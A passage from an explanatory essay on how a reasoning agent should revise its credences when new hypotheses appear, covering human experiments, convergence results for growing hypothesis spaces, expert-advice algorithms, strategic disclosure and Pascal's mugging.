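In slides from 2023, Becker and colleagues also report a bias in these estimates. After a surprise, people gave the new color and the colors still unseen more marbles in total than they had given to all unseen colors before. But some increase is correct, because drawing a new color is evidence that such colors are common. Under Ewens's rule with θ = 1, the chance of a new color after nine draws is 0.10. If the tenth draw is a new color, the chance that the next draw is that color or one still unseen should be 2/11, or about 0.18. A significant increase therefore shows a bias only if it is larger than the evidence justifies.

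### When the urn itself might have changed

Someone who ignores how a new possibility bears on the old ones will also keep the old ratios. To distinguish this person from a thoughtful reverse Bayesian, an experiment needs a case where the ratios should change. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered such an experiment with 241 participants, who made 40 draws from each of three urns. The mix of colors might change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. All participants knew this, and half also knew that the new mix would have five equally common colors.

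Suppose one of these better-informed participants estimates that there are 54 red marbles, 36 blue and 10 of unseen colors. After a change has become possible, she draws a green marble. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a change happened, and red and blue would be among the five new colors with 20 marbles each, she should now expect 37 red marbles (halfway between 54 and 20) and 28 blue (halfway between 36 and 20). The ratio of red to blue falls from 1.5 to about 1.3, and it approaches 1 as she becomes surer of the change.

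The 2025 article reports that when a change of regime is possible, people do abandon the old ratios and eventually replace their model of the old world with a completely different one, so their earlier steadiness was not just inertia. Ortoleva's rule prescribes dropping a model wholesale after improbable data, but an ordinary Bayesian who gradually became sure of the change would end up with much the same beliefs. Participants had also been told that the regime might change, and when, which is an advantage that an agent in a server room usually lacks.

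### Do attitudes to risk stay the same?

Karni and Vierø's derivation assumes that agents who become aware of new possibilities still rank familiar gambles the same way. Experimenters can test this without measuring credences. In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) had 437 people at the University of California, Davis, choose repeatedly between a lottery and a sure payment of $9 to $16.50. The first and third phases used the same lottery.

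The second phase used another lottery, and one group saw only part of it. The screen listed prizes of $14, $20 and $25, with relative likelihoods of 12, 12 and 1. It left out prizes of $0 and $8, each with a relative likelihood of 6. The lottery was worth $13 on average but appeared to be worth $17.32, more than any of the sure payments. When a hidden prize came up, the screen announced a surprise and added that prize to the list. Two other groups saw question marks in place of the hidden prizes, a fourth saw every prize but not every likelihood, and a control group saw everything.

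Ma and Schipper found no significant difference between the groups in how much people valued the familiar lottery in the third phase, or in how much that value had changed since the first phase. Only 263 of the 431 people in the main analysis chose consistently in the third phase, while the rest switched back and forth between the lottery and the sure payments. Such inconsistency can hide a real effect, although the result was the same among the consistent participants.

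Ma and Schipper found no clear effect of unawareness on risk attitudes, but they point out that this supports the assumption of no effect only for the lottery they used. A clear difference would have been stronger evidence, because it would have shown that unawareness affects risk attitudes. The people in the study were also surprised about a different lottery from the one they then had to value.

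Other experiments did find effects on risk-taking. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion*, report that people who had made choices with very incomplete knowledge of the possible outcomes later took fewer risks, even when they had full information. Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, gave people a task whose solutions were hard to find but easy to check, so that they noticed how much they had missed. Noticing this did not by itself change how much risk they took. But when they had missed a lot, they were more cautious about a gamble described in terms of the task than about a neutral one. People in the control treatment showed no such difference.

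One possible explanation is that people who have just missed something suspect that the description of a related gamble is also incomplete. Their caution would then come from suspecting hidden outcomes rather than from a new attitude to risk. This difference matters when inferring credences from bets, as Karni and Vierø do. An engineer who refuses a bet on the disk just after learning about power faults may have lowered her credence in a disk fault, become more averse to risk, or begun to wonder what else is missing.

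### What a list leaves out

Psychologists had studied omitted possibilities long before economists tested reverse Bayesianism. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. They presented the possible causes in a *fault tree*, a diagram that groups causes of a failure into branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, with a last branch for "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one with several branches missing.

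People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined. When those three branches were missing, people should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. With a second shortened tree, which left out the battery, fuel and engine branches, they attributed 23% to "all other problems" instead of the expected 61%. Car mechanics also underestimated the share of failures that belonged to the missing branches.

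The averages for the first short tree fit the ratio rule well. The battery was 1.37 times as likely as the fuel system on the full tree and 1.40 times as likely on the short one. The second short tree fit less well, since the ratio of starting-system to ignition failures fell from 1.35 to 1.04. So people can keep the old ratios and still badly misjudge the total probability of the listed causes. Some of the shortfall may not be an error, because a person who sees no branch for the starting system could reasonably count a dead starter as a "battery" problem.

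Splitting one branch into two also increased its total share. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such effects in 1994 with *support theory*, on which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), and the judged probability that A holds and not B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The key assumption is that unpacking a description into its parts can increase its support but never reduce it. In one study, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%. Splitting up unnatural causes in the same way raised their estimated share from 32% to 53%, so the separate estimates for all deaths totaled 126%.

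Suppose an engineer's support is 4 for a disk fault, 2 for a memory fault and 1 for "something else", which gives "something else" a probability of 1/7, or 0.14. Someone then splits "something else" into "power supply" and "anything else", for which the engineer's support is 1 and 0.8. Their combined probability is now 1.8/7.8, or 0.23. The disk fault is still twice as likely as the memory fault, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But if the engineer has learned only a finer description, the combined probability should have stayed at 0.14.

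Unpacking may still improve a judgment, because a mention of the power supply can remind the engineer of past failures that the old estimate left out. But describing any other branch in more detail would have the same effect. The engineer could guard against this by dividing every branch equally finely or by checking the totals against a repair log.

### What a designer can learn from people

None of these experiments can establish that reverse Bayesianism is the right rule. In the first urn experiment, the set-up made constant ratios correct, so the data only measured how close people came to them. In Mahtani's coin case, keeping the ratios constant would be a mistake even if most people did it. Steady behavior with urns also doesn't answer Steele and Stefánsson, who deny that there is a general notion of conservative belief change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities.

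The experiments show that keeping ratios constant is feasible without a calculator. They also help a designer who takes probabilities from people. An expert who lists five causes of failure and gives 5% to "other" has probably set that figure too low, and an easy way to check is to ask for more causes before asking for any probabilities. The fault-tree results don't provide a correction factor, though, because the shortfall depended on which branches were missing. Where a log of failures exists, the methods for estimating novelty from past cases are a better guide.

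### Language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they might share people's trouble with missing options. Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), without trying to mislead the models. They replaced the correct answer in each of 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". A model that can rule out every wrong answer should do as well as before, but all six models did worse. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

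The models were too reluctant to choose the catch-all, which resembles the fault-tree result. But the test was small, it recorded answers rather than probabilities, and much stronger models have since appeared. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers were consistent with probability theory. Often they were not, and the errors resembled people's.

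*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites question-answering research in which asking for several candidate answers at once, or for a full probability distribution, made some models' confidence more accurate on some sets of questions. However, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) finds that asking for several estimates does not consistently reduce bias.

These results don't show whether a language model keeps the ratios between old possibilities when it meets a new one. A direct test could adapt EvolveCast, in which, according to *Hearsay or Fact?*, models give a forecast before and after a news item. The researcher would replace the news item with a new explanation and include some cases in which the ratios should change. The explanation would need careful wording because it can also carry evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports finding no earlier work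 that compared how far models' probabilities moved when they got the same information as something they had learned and as something a person said. The engineer's question about the power supply raises the same issue for the diagnostic agent.

A designer can have the model propose new distinctions and ordinary code recalculate the credences, as in BALAR, rather than rely on the model to revise them. The code can apply the ratio rule exactly, or depart from it when the agent has recorded a reason to.

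Code can't make up for possibilities the model never proposes. If the model kept returning to familiar explanations, the agent's list of hypotheses could stay short even if the agent revised its credences perfectly whenever the list grew.

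## Which rules stop a stream of new hypotheses from taking over?

A language model that proposes hypotheses may also produce too many of them. It could give the diagnostic agent a new explanation every minute, each plausible enough to deserve a little credence but nearly all of them false. The agent needs a rule that lets a true new hypothesis come to dominate its predictions but prevents a stream of false ones from doing so. The versions of open-minded Bayesianism described earlier don't guarantee this, but a fairly small change to one of them does.

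### Dilution and overfitting

*Dilution* occurs when each new hypothesis takes a share of the credence in all earlier ones. If each takes 5%, twenty new hypotheses leave the original ones with 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of their original credence. Ninety leave them with about 1%, even though no data have counted against them.

The agent can prevent dilution by giving later newcomers smaller shares of probability, if the shares shrink fast enough. If the first newcomer takes 5% and each later one takes half the share of the one before, the original hypotheses keep about 90% however many arrive. Equal division shrinks the shares too slowly. Each of N hypotheses gets 1/N, so the original hypotheses' combined share approaches 0 as N grows. In general, the original hypotheses keep a lasting share only if the newcomers' shares add up to a finite total.

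*Overfitting* occurs when someone shapes a newcomer to match data the agent has already recorded. Suppose an agent has watched ten tosses of a coin that it takes to be fair. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. Someone then proposes that the coin was certain to produce exactly the observed sequence and is certain to land heads next. This hypothesis has likelihood 1 on the old tosses. If the agent gives it a prior of 0.01 and scores it on those tosses, its credence becomes

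0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91

The agent now expects heads with probability 0.96. Tails would rule out the new hypothesis, but someone could then propose another that fits all eleven tosses. A smaller prior only delays the problem, because each further toss halves the fair coin's likelihood. After twenty tosses, a hypothesis that fits them all reaches a posterior probability of 0.91 even if its prior was 1 in 100,000.

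### Losing a truth that is already on the list

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if the true hypothesis has a positive prior in a fixed hypothesis space, a Bayesian agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide investigate whether this convergence still holds when the space can grow.

In this framework, the data are an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the next digit based on the digits so far. The agent starts with finitely many hypotheses. Others arrive from outside, possibly in response to the data, and the agent must accept them all. The question is whether its forecasts of the next digit approach the true probabilities once the true hypothesis has arrived.

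If only finitely many hypotheses ever arrive, the usual Bayesian guarantees apply after the last arrival, because the agent is then an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list. But the agent doesn't know when the truth is on its list, so it can't know when to stop accepting new hypotheses.

An endless stream of new hypotheses can make the silent version fail through dilution alone. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has this hypothesis. New hypotheses keep arriving, each assigning probability 1 to tails on the next toss, and the agent gives each one a credence of 0.15. Even if all its remaining credence is on the truth, its probability for tails is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1, or about 0.24, when it should be 0.10. The next head eliminates that hypothesis, but another replaces it, so the agent's forecasts never settle. The retroactive variant fails in the same way, since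 the agent can choose whatever prior leads to 0.15. Even a small prior is enough if the new hypothesis overfits the past data. After ten typical tosses of this coin, a hypothesis that fits all of them needs a prior of only 1/200 to get a credence above 0.1.

The hybrid version looks safer because newcomers must draw their priors from a limited reserve. However, Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a stream that defeats it with certainty. Here is an example with numbers:

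1. The truth is a fair coin, which has a prior of 7/8. The reserve holds the other 1/8.
2. Each newcomer takes half of what is left in the reserve, so their priors are 1/16, 1/32 and so on.
3. The first newcomer arrives after seven tosses. Each later one waits one toss longer than the one before.
4. Every newcomer fits all the tosses so far perfectly, gives the next toss a 90% chance of landing heads, and treats the coin as fair after that.

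The longer waits make up for the smaller priors, because each extra toss halves the likelihood of the older hypotheses and so cancels the halving of the newcomer's prior. Every newcomer therefore arrives with a credence of at least 0.8 and raises the agent's probability for heads to at least 0.72. This happens infinitely often, however the coin lands. Later hypotheses therefore get far too much probability, which is the opposite of Earman's worry about later theories.

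The agent can fail even though the fair coin keeps its prior of 7/8 throughout. This doesn't contradict the 1962 theorem, which applies to an agent that had the whole list of hypotheses from the start. Such an agent would have used the overfitted hypotheses to predict the early tosses, and their predictions would have been perfect. The real agent adds each overfitted hypothesis only after the tosses it fits, so it suffers from the hypothesis's bad prediction of the next toss without having benefited from the good ones.

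### The forward-looking rule

Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking rule has two parts:

- Limited priors: newcomers draw their priors from a reserve of definite size, as in the hybrid version.
- Neutral likelihoods: the agent sets a newcomer's likelihood on past data equal to the probability that the agent itself gave those data.

To find that probability, the agent multiplies together the probabilities it actually gave to each outcome just before seeing it. In the coin example, it gave each of the ten tosses a probability of 1/2, so the product is 1/1,024. The newcomer now gets this likelihood instead of 1, and its credence is

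0.01 × 1/1,024 / (0.01 × 1/1,024 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) = 0.01

The agent's probability for heads on the next toss is then 0.505 instead of 0.96. The new hypothesis can still gain credence, but only by predicting future tosses better than the other hypotheses do.

The agent needs both parts of the rule. Neutral likelihoods alone would not stop dilution by newcomers that take 5% each, and the hybrid version shows that limited priors alone do not stop overfitting. Together they ensure that if the reserve holds τ when the true hypothesis arrives, all later arrivals combined can reduce the truth's share by a factor of no less than 1 − τ. (Newcomers may take more than that later, but only by predicting well.) Sterkenburg and de Heide use this to prove that, for any data x₁…xₙ after the truth H\* arrives,

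(probability the agent gave x₁…xₙ, one step at a time) ≥ a × P(x₁…xₙ | H\*)

where a is 1 − τ times the truth's credence on arrival. Since a doesn't depend on n, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies again, and the agent's forecasts of the next outcome almost surely approach the true probabilities.

The inequality also limits how long this can take. Suppose the truth arrives with credence 0.01 while the reserve holds 0.1, so that a = 0.009. By Pinsker's inequality, the agent loses at least 0.02 in expected logarithmic score each time its forecast misses the true probability by 0.1 or more. Its total expected loss is at most log(1/0.009), or about 4.7. The agent should therefore expect to make no more than about 235 forecasts that bad, even if false hypotheses keep arriving forever.

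A bound on the number of bad forecasts helps answer the complaint that long-run convergence is worth little to an agent that has to act now. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a broader "forward-looking Bayesianism", which judges priors by whether the later credences converge on the truth. According to the paper, the idea appears in 1963 work by the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The bound makes that standard more useful in practice, though 235 bad forecasts could still be too many for an agent that repairs servers.

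The guarantee covers the next outcome, and Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture, but don't prove, that it extends to forecasts further ahead. It also assumes a fixed (but possibly unknown) connection between the data and the hypotheses that people will propose in response. They acknowledge that this assumption fits poorly with the idea of open-ended discovery. But the sequences on which an ordinary Bayesian fails to converge also depend on its hypotheses and their exact priors, so this isn't a special defect of their rule.

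### Forecasters who join late

Sterkenburg and de Heide borrowed the neutral likelihood from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. An "expert" is any source of forecasts, such as a person, program or statistical model. In each round, a learner combines the experts' forecasts into its own, sees the outcome, and assigns a loss to its own forecast and to each expert's. Its *regret* against an expert is its total loss minus that expert's. Nobody has to assume that any expert is right or that the data come from any probability distribution.

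*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) studies learners whose experts can arrive at any time. A late arrival made no forecasts in the earlier rounds, so the learner needs a way to compare it with the others. The paper uses the *abstention trick*, which Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk identified in 2009. The learner treats an absent expert as if it had made the same forecast as the learner. This isn't circular, because the learner's forecast is an average over the experts, and adding an expert who agrees with an average doesn't change it. The learner can therefore average the experts who are present and assign the result to those who are absent.

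Their simplest algorithm, GrowingHedge, works as follows:

1. When an expert joins, give it a weight of π × exp(−ηL), where π is its starting weight and L is the learner's own total loss so far.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the current experts' forecasts.
3. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss in that round).

The learning rate η controls how strongly the weights respond to losses, and the type of loss determines how large η can be. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and for it η is 1. Then exp(−L) is the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to past outcomes, which is the likelihood a newcomer gets under the forward-looking rule.

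With starting weights of 1/(τm), Mourtada and Maillard prove that the learner's regret against an expert, counted from the round in which that expert joined, satisfies

regret since entry ≤ (1/η) × (log m + log τ + log(1 + log T))

Here τ is now the round in which the expert joined, m is the number of experts that joined in that round, and T is the current round. Logarithms are natural. The bound holds because the regret is at most 1/η times log(W/w), where W is the sum of all starting weights and w is this expert's starting weight. The weights of the experts that join in round t add up to 1/t, so W is at most 1 + log T after T rounds. Since w is 1/(τm), taking the log of W/w gives the three terms.

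Suppose one expert joins in every round. For the one that joined in round 100, the bound on log loss after 10,000 rounds is

log 1 + log 100 + log(1 + log 10,000) ≈ 0 + 4.6 + 2.3 = 6.9

Log loss is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural. A regret of 6.9 nats means the learner gave the 9,901 outcomes since round 100 a joint probability about a thousandth of what the expert gave them. The regret averages only 0.0007 nats per round, even though 9,900 other experts joined later. For squared error, with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, η is 1/2, so the bound doubles to 13.9 in units of squared error.

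The choice of starting weights matters less than one might expect. If all experts start with a weight of 1, every expert's bound becomes log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. This is worse for the expert from round 100 but better for any that joined after about round 980. Dilution is much less serious when the only goal is low regret, because an expert whose share has fallen to 1/10,000 can still recover if it predicts well, and the logarithm of 10,000 is small.

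But low regret is a weaker goal than truth-convergence. Starting weights of 1/τ, like equal ones, have no finite total, so the regret bound keeps growing, though extremely slowly. That bound alone doesn't rule out an endless series of bad forecasts, as long as they become rare enough. To get Sterkenburg and de Heide's guarantee, an agent has to use starting weights with a finite total. Mourtada and Maillard mostly avoid such weights, though their method allows them, because the resulting bounds are generally worse or harder to interpret.

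Mourtada and Maillard also handle cases where the best expert changes over time. In round t, one of their algorithms redistributes a fraction 1/t of the total weight among all the experts according to their starting weights. An expert that predicted badly for years can regain weight quickly if a software update makes it accurate. Each switch between experts adds a few logarithmic terms to the regret bound. All of these algorithms update every current expert in every round, so a learner that never removes experts needs more computation per round as new ones arrive.

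### Newer results

Researchers still measure regret this way. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) adds one expert from an infinite list at each stage, makes each stage twice as long as the last, and bounds the regret against each expert from its entry onward. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers systems that pass some decisions to human or automated specialists who come and go. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) also counts regret against an expert only in rounds when that expert is active.

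*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2025) applies the abstention trick to temperature forecasts. Some of the experts are deliberately extreme, such as one whose forecast is too high only 10% of the time. An ordinary learner soon gives this expert almost no weight because it is too cold on average, although it may be the best guide to a sudden cold spell. The method keeps such experts "asleep" until a separate program predicts that the combined forecast will be too far off in one direction. A sleeping expert is assigned the combined forecast and its loss, so it isn't penalized for days when it wasn't needed. This change made the combined forecast react faster and reduced both its typical error and the number of large errors.

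Once the temperature is known, the forecasters can see how well every expert would have done. A learner often can't see this when the newcomers are actions. A doctor learns only how well the chosen drug worked, and the diagnostic agent learns only whether the repair it tried worked. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (Zheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) studies this harder problem. One of its examples is non-small cell lung cancer, for which the United States had 1 approved targeted drug or immunotherapy in 2003 and 36 in 2025.

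In this method, each new option first goes through a quick screening test against the surviving options. The learner drops it if it is clearly worse and otherwise lets it compete fully. Regret is measured against the best option available at each moment. Under conditions that limit how abruptly better options can appear, the expected regret grows roughly like √(K log K × T), where K is the number of options that have arrived and T is the number of trials. The average regret per trial then approaches 0 if K grows slowly enough. If arrivals are unrestricted, there may be no method that achieves this.

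Suppose the best option was there from the start and every newcomer is clearly worse. A learner that does well on all problems of this kind provably still has to test each newcomer, because any of them might have been better. The reward it loses by testing each one grows with the logarithm of the time remaining after that newcomer arrives. No choice of prior can remove this loss, which is a good reason not to add hypotheses carelessly when the agent can only test them by acting.

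Limited capacity can also make new options hard to test. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, consider a company that can run at most M language models at once and can change its selection only at K update points. If N new models arrive while it answers T queries, its regret includes a term of order N × T/(M × K), which they call a "model-discovery bottleneck". The company has M × K places in which to try a model. With 5 models at a time and 12 update points, it has 60 places, so it can't try 100 new models even once each. If the company chooses the number of update points well, its total regret grows like T^(2/3), and no method can make it grow more slowly. An agent that can keep only a few detailed hypotheses in memory may have a similar problem, since it has to drop an old hypothesis to test a new one.

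### What a true newcomer loses

The forward-looking rule gives a hypothesis that explains the old data well no more credit than one that merely copies them. Suppose the ten tosses in the coin example were all heads, and the new hypothesis is that the coin has two heads. If this is true, the agent has to see ten more heads before its credence reaches 0.91, the level it would have reached immediately if the hypothesis had received full credit for the first ten tosses.

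The delay is short when new data arrive quickly and the hypotheses make very different predictions. After the 16 restarts in 25 load peaks, the diagnostic agent was almost certain of a memory fault. If it adds the power fault with a credence of 0.01 and doesn't count the old record in its favor, three more restarts in a row raise that credence to 0.98. A much smaller starting credence also does limited harm. If each new hypothesis gets half of what remains in a reserve of 0.1, the twentieth gets about 1 in 10 million. If the twentieth is the power fault and it is true, its credence still matches the memory fault's after only about 11 load peaks, on average. So Earman's worry about shrinking priors isn't very serious for this agent.

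This problem is more serious when data are scarce. Under this rule, Mercury's orbit would have given general relativity no support in 1915, and physicists would have had to wait for new observations. The server's owner may also have to choose a repair before the next restart, because restarting could destroy data.

Polson and Sokolov describe the opposite practice of scoring a new model on all the old data, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called "extending the conversation". This is the better choice for a single serious proposal that nobody has fitted to the data, but it is dangerous when applied to every hypothesis in an endless stream.

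### Partial credit without losing the guarantee

The forward-looking rule also gives some new hypotheses too much credence. If someone suggests after ten heads that the coin always lands tails, a neutral likelihood gives this hypothesis the same credence as any other new hypothesis with the same prior, although the data have already ruled it out. The agent can safely give less credence, or none, to a new hypothesis that fits the old data badly, because Sterkenburg and de Heide's proof works as long as the hypothesis's credence on arrival is no higher than its share of the reserve.

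Giving extra credit to good hypotheses is harder, but another rule allows some. The agent limits new hypotheses' credences on arrival rather than their priors. No new hypothesis may start above a maximum, which must be less than 1, and the starting credences of all new hypotheses may not add up to more than a fixed total, which can be larger than 1. Within these limits, the agent can give as much credit for old data as it likes and still converge on the truth.

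For example, suppose the maximum is 0.9 and the total is 2. The overfitted coin hypothesis would start at 0.9 instead of 0.91. A second one like it could also start at 0.9, leaving 0.2 for all later newcomers. Newcomers can therefore badly mislead the agent on arrival only twice. But a true hypothesis that arrives third can start no higher than 0.2, and an opponent could use up the total on purpose. Sterkenburg and de Heide regard this rule mainly as a technical device and prefer the forward-looking rule, because that rule's reserve can naturally be interpreted as the prior of a catch-all.

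The agent could also add fewer hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that scientists normally look for new hypotheses only when the current ones fit badly, and that a formal check of the model could control when an agent does so. If the checks eventually stop the agent from adding hypotheses, every version of open-minded Bayesianism converges, provided the true hypothesis is already on the list. But a stricter check, which lets in fewer false hypotheses, may also keep out the true one. In her dissertation, *Bayesian learning*, de Heide (2021) notes that their work covers only how to add new hypotheses, so when to add them remains open.

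As a further compromise, the agent can combine both rules using prediction with expert advice. It runs one copy of itself that gives new hypotheses full credit for old data and another that uses the forward-looking rule, then averages their forecasts, starting with equal weights. Its total log loss exceeds that of the better copy by at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats. It also keeps the guarantee of truth-convergence, because the average gives any data at least half the probability that the forward-looking copy does.

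In the coin example, the full-credit copy gives heads a probability of 0.96 on the next toss and the forward-looking copy gives it 0.505, so the agent's forecast is 0.73. If the coin lands heads, the full-credit copy's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If it lands tails, the weight falls to 0.08, so that copy will have little influence when the next overfitted hypothesis arrives.

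## Can others manipulate an agent by choosing which possibilities to raise?

A flood of false hypotheses can mislead an agent even if nobody intends it to. Someone who knows how the agent revises its credences can also steer it on purpose, without lying. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* points out that even a tautology can do this. Suppose someone tells a buyer that her contractor's costs "could be of this kind or not". This gives her no information, so if she already had credence 0 in that kind of cost, she has no reason to change her mind, but if she had never thought of it, she may now reassess all her credences.

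Manipulation of this sort works by selecting which possibilities an agent considers, or how it divides them, without saying anything false.

### Splitting, bundling and selecting

Suppose the diagnostic agent has credence 1/3 each in a disk fault, a memory fault and a network-card fault. The company that supplied the disk would like the agent to blame the memory, so its technician lists eight real ways memory can fail. The agent's list now has ten possibilities, and eight of them are memory faults. If the agent divides its credence equally among the ten, its credence in a memory fault rises from 1/3 to 8/10, although it has learned nothing about the server. Under the ratio rule, the eight versions split the original 1/3 and get 1/24 each, and the total would still be 1/3 if the technician listed eighty.

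This is a good practical reason to use the ratio rule for refinements that outsiders propose, even if Pettigrew is right that equal division is sometimes reasonable.

The ratio rule gives much less protection against wholly new possibilities, because it doesn't determine what share they get. Suppose the agent gives each one a tenth of its credence. If the technician first mentions a power fault and then describes eight versions of it, the total for power faults is 0.1. If he instead presents the eight versions one at a time as separate discoveries, the agent expands its hypothesis space eight times, and the total is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. The agent could prevent this by checking whether each new possibility belongs with an earlier one. It could also make all new possibilities share a limited reserve of credence, but then a manipulator who speaks first can use up most of the reserve on decoys.

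An agent that corrects its ratios when a new distinction bears on old data can also be manipulated by someone who mentions only the distinctions that favor one answer. Suppose ten independent distinctions bear on whether a fault is in the disk or the memory. Five double the odds of a memory fault and five halve them, so an agent that knew all ten would end up with the odds it started with. If the technician mentions only the first five, the odds rise 32-fold, and an agent that began at even odds becomes 97% confident in a memory fault. Its calculations are all correct, but it has wrongly ignored how the technician chose what to mention.

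### What informed people reveal and conceal

In many economic models, an agent can protect itself by treating silence as evidence. A seller with a good inspection report would show it, so buyers assume the worst of a seller who doesn't, and this pushes nearly everyone to disclose. But disclosure can also make an agent aware of new possibilities, and *Dynamic Awareness* notes that this can change beliefs and behavior in subtle ways. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showed in 2021 that the argument fails if the buyer has never thought of what the report covers, because she can't wonder why nobody mentioned it.

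Francetich and Schipper analyze who would raise new possibilities in such a case. A buyer wants to order a product from a contractor. The contractor knows his own cost per unit and every cost a contractor might have, but the buyer has thought of only some of these costs. He can first tell her about other possible costs, but he cannot credibly tell her which one is his. She then revises her credences and offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment. He picks one or walks away.

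Suppose a contractor's cost could be 0.99, 1.99 or 2.99, and the buyer has thought only of the first two. A contractor with low costs can always take the contract designed for one with higher costs, so the buyer has to leave him enough profit to make his own contract at least as attractive. Adding a contract for a more expensive contractor therefore raises the profits of all the cheaper ones. The table uses a value function from one of the paper's examples, in which q units are worth 50q − 0.25q² to the buyer, and assumes that she considers each cost she has thought of equally likely.

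| Contractor's cost per unit | Profit if he stays silent | Profit if he mentions the cost of 2.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 94.98 | 184.98 |
| 1.99 | 0.94 | 90.94 |
| 2.99 | 0 (he walks away) | 0.90 |

All three contractors want to speak. The most expensive one would otherwise get no acceptable offer, but the two cheaper ones gain far more, because each gets an extra 90 for the same work by truthfully telling the buyer that some contractors have higher costs.

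Reverse Bayesianism makes these gains easier to predict. How much the buyer orders from the 1.99 contractor depends on the ratio of her credences in 0.99 and 1.99. If she can't rule out either cost, that ratio stays the same and she still orders 94 units. The contractor can therefore expect to gain without knowing exactly how much credence she will give to the new cost. A rule that resists splitting is also predictable, so it is easier to exploit.

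The result also needs a condition that Francetich and Schipper call *wariness*, which requires the buyer to give some credence to any new highest or lowest cost she learns of. Otherwise she could hear about a cost of 2.99, dismiss it and keep her old menu. Wariness doesn't require her to give credence to every new cost in between. Francetich and Schipper consider that requirement too strong, because she could then never rule out a new type, even when the contractor's decision to speak reveals his type.

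When there are more than three possible costs, a low-cost contractor may prefer not to mention one the buyer has overlooked. In an example with five, the buyer initially overlooks the highest, and the lowest-cost contractor earns 278.98 if he says nothing. If he mentions it, she may conclude that only a high-cost contractor would have done so and design her menu for the two highest costs. He would then earn 277.92.

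The outcome reverses if the buyer has overlooked the *lowest* cost. A contractor with a cost of 0.99 can then pass for one with a cost of 1.99 and earn about 189. If he mentions that costs of 0.99 exist, she infers that his cost is 0.99 and offers a contract under which he earns less than 1. Contractors with higher costs don't want her to know about cheaper ones either, so nobody tells her. Francetich and Schipper summarize their results as "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld."

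The diagnostic agent should expect something similar from people who sell repairs. They have a reason to mention expensive faults that make their offer look cheap, but not a simple fix. The agent can apply the ratio rule perfectly and still overpay, because the rule can't correct for possibilities nobody has mentioned.

Hearing from several informed people can help. Francetich and Schipper describe a procedure by Pram and Schipper (2025) in which a mediator collects the possibilities implied by everyone's reports and shares them with all participants. The participants can then make their reports more detailed, and this repeats until nobody wants to add anything. In procurement, a version works as an auction among competing suppliers and leads to an efficient outcome. Researchers don't yet know whether it can also be made to get the buyer the best deal.

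### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

A new possibility can determine what an agent does even when the agent gives it almost no credence, if the stakes are high enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced this problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of simulated people unless he gets it.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue between a mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who values happy days of life without limit. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. When the mugger promises to bring back many times the money tomorrow, Pascal sensibly replies that the mugger is less likely to keep a bigger promise. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that would make any promise easy to keep. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance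 that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, compared with one for the money, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that uses a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's. Such a prior penalizes long descriptions but not large numbers, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to describe a threat to 10^(10^10) people than a threat to 10^10. The larger threat's prior probability is about a million times smaller, but its stakes are greater by a factor with almost ten billion digits.

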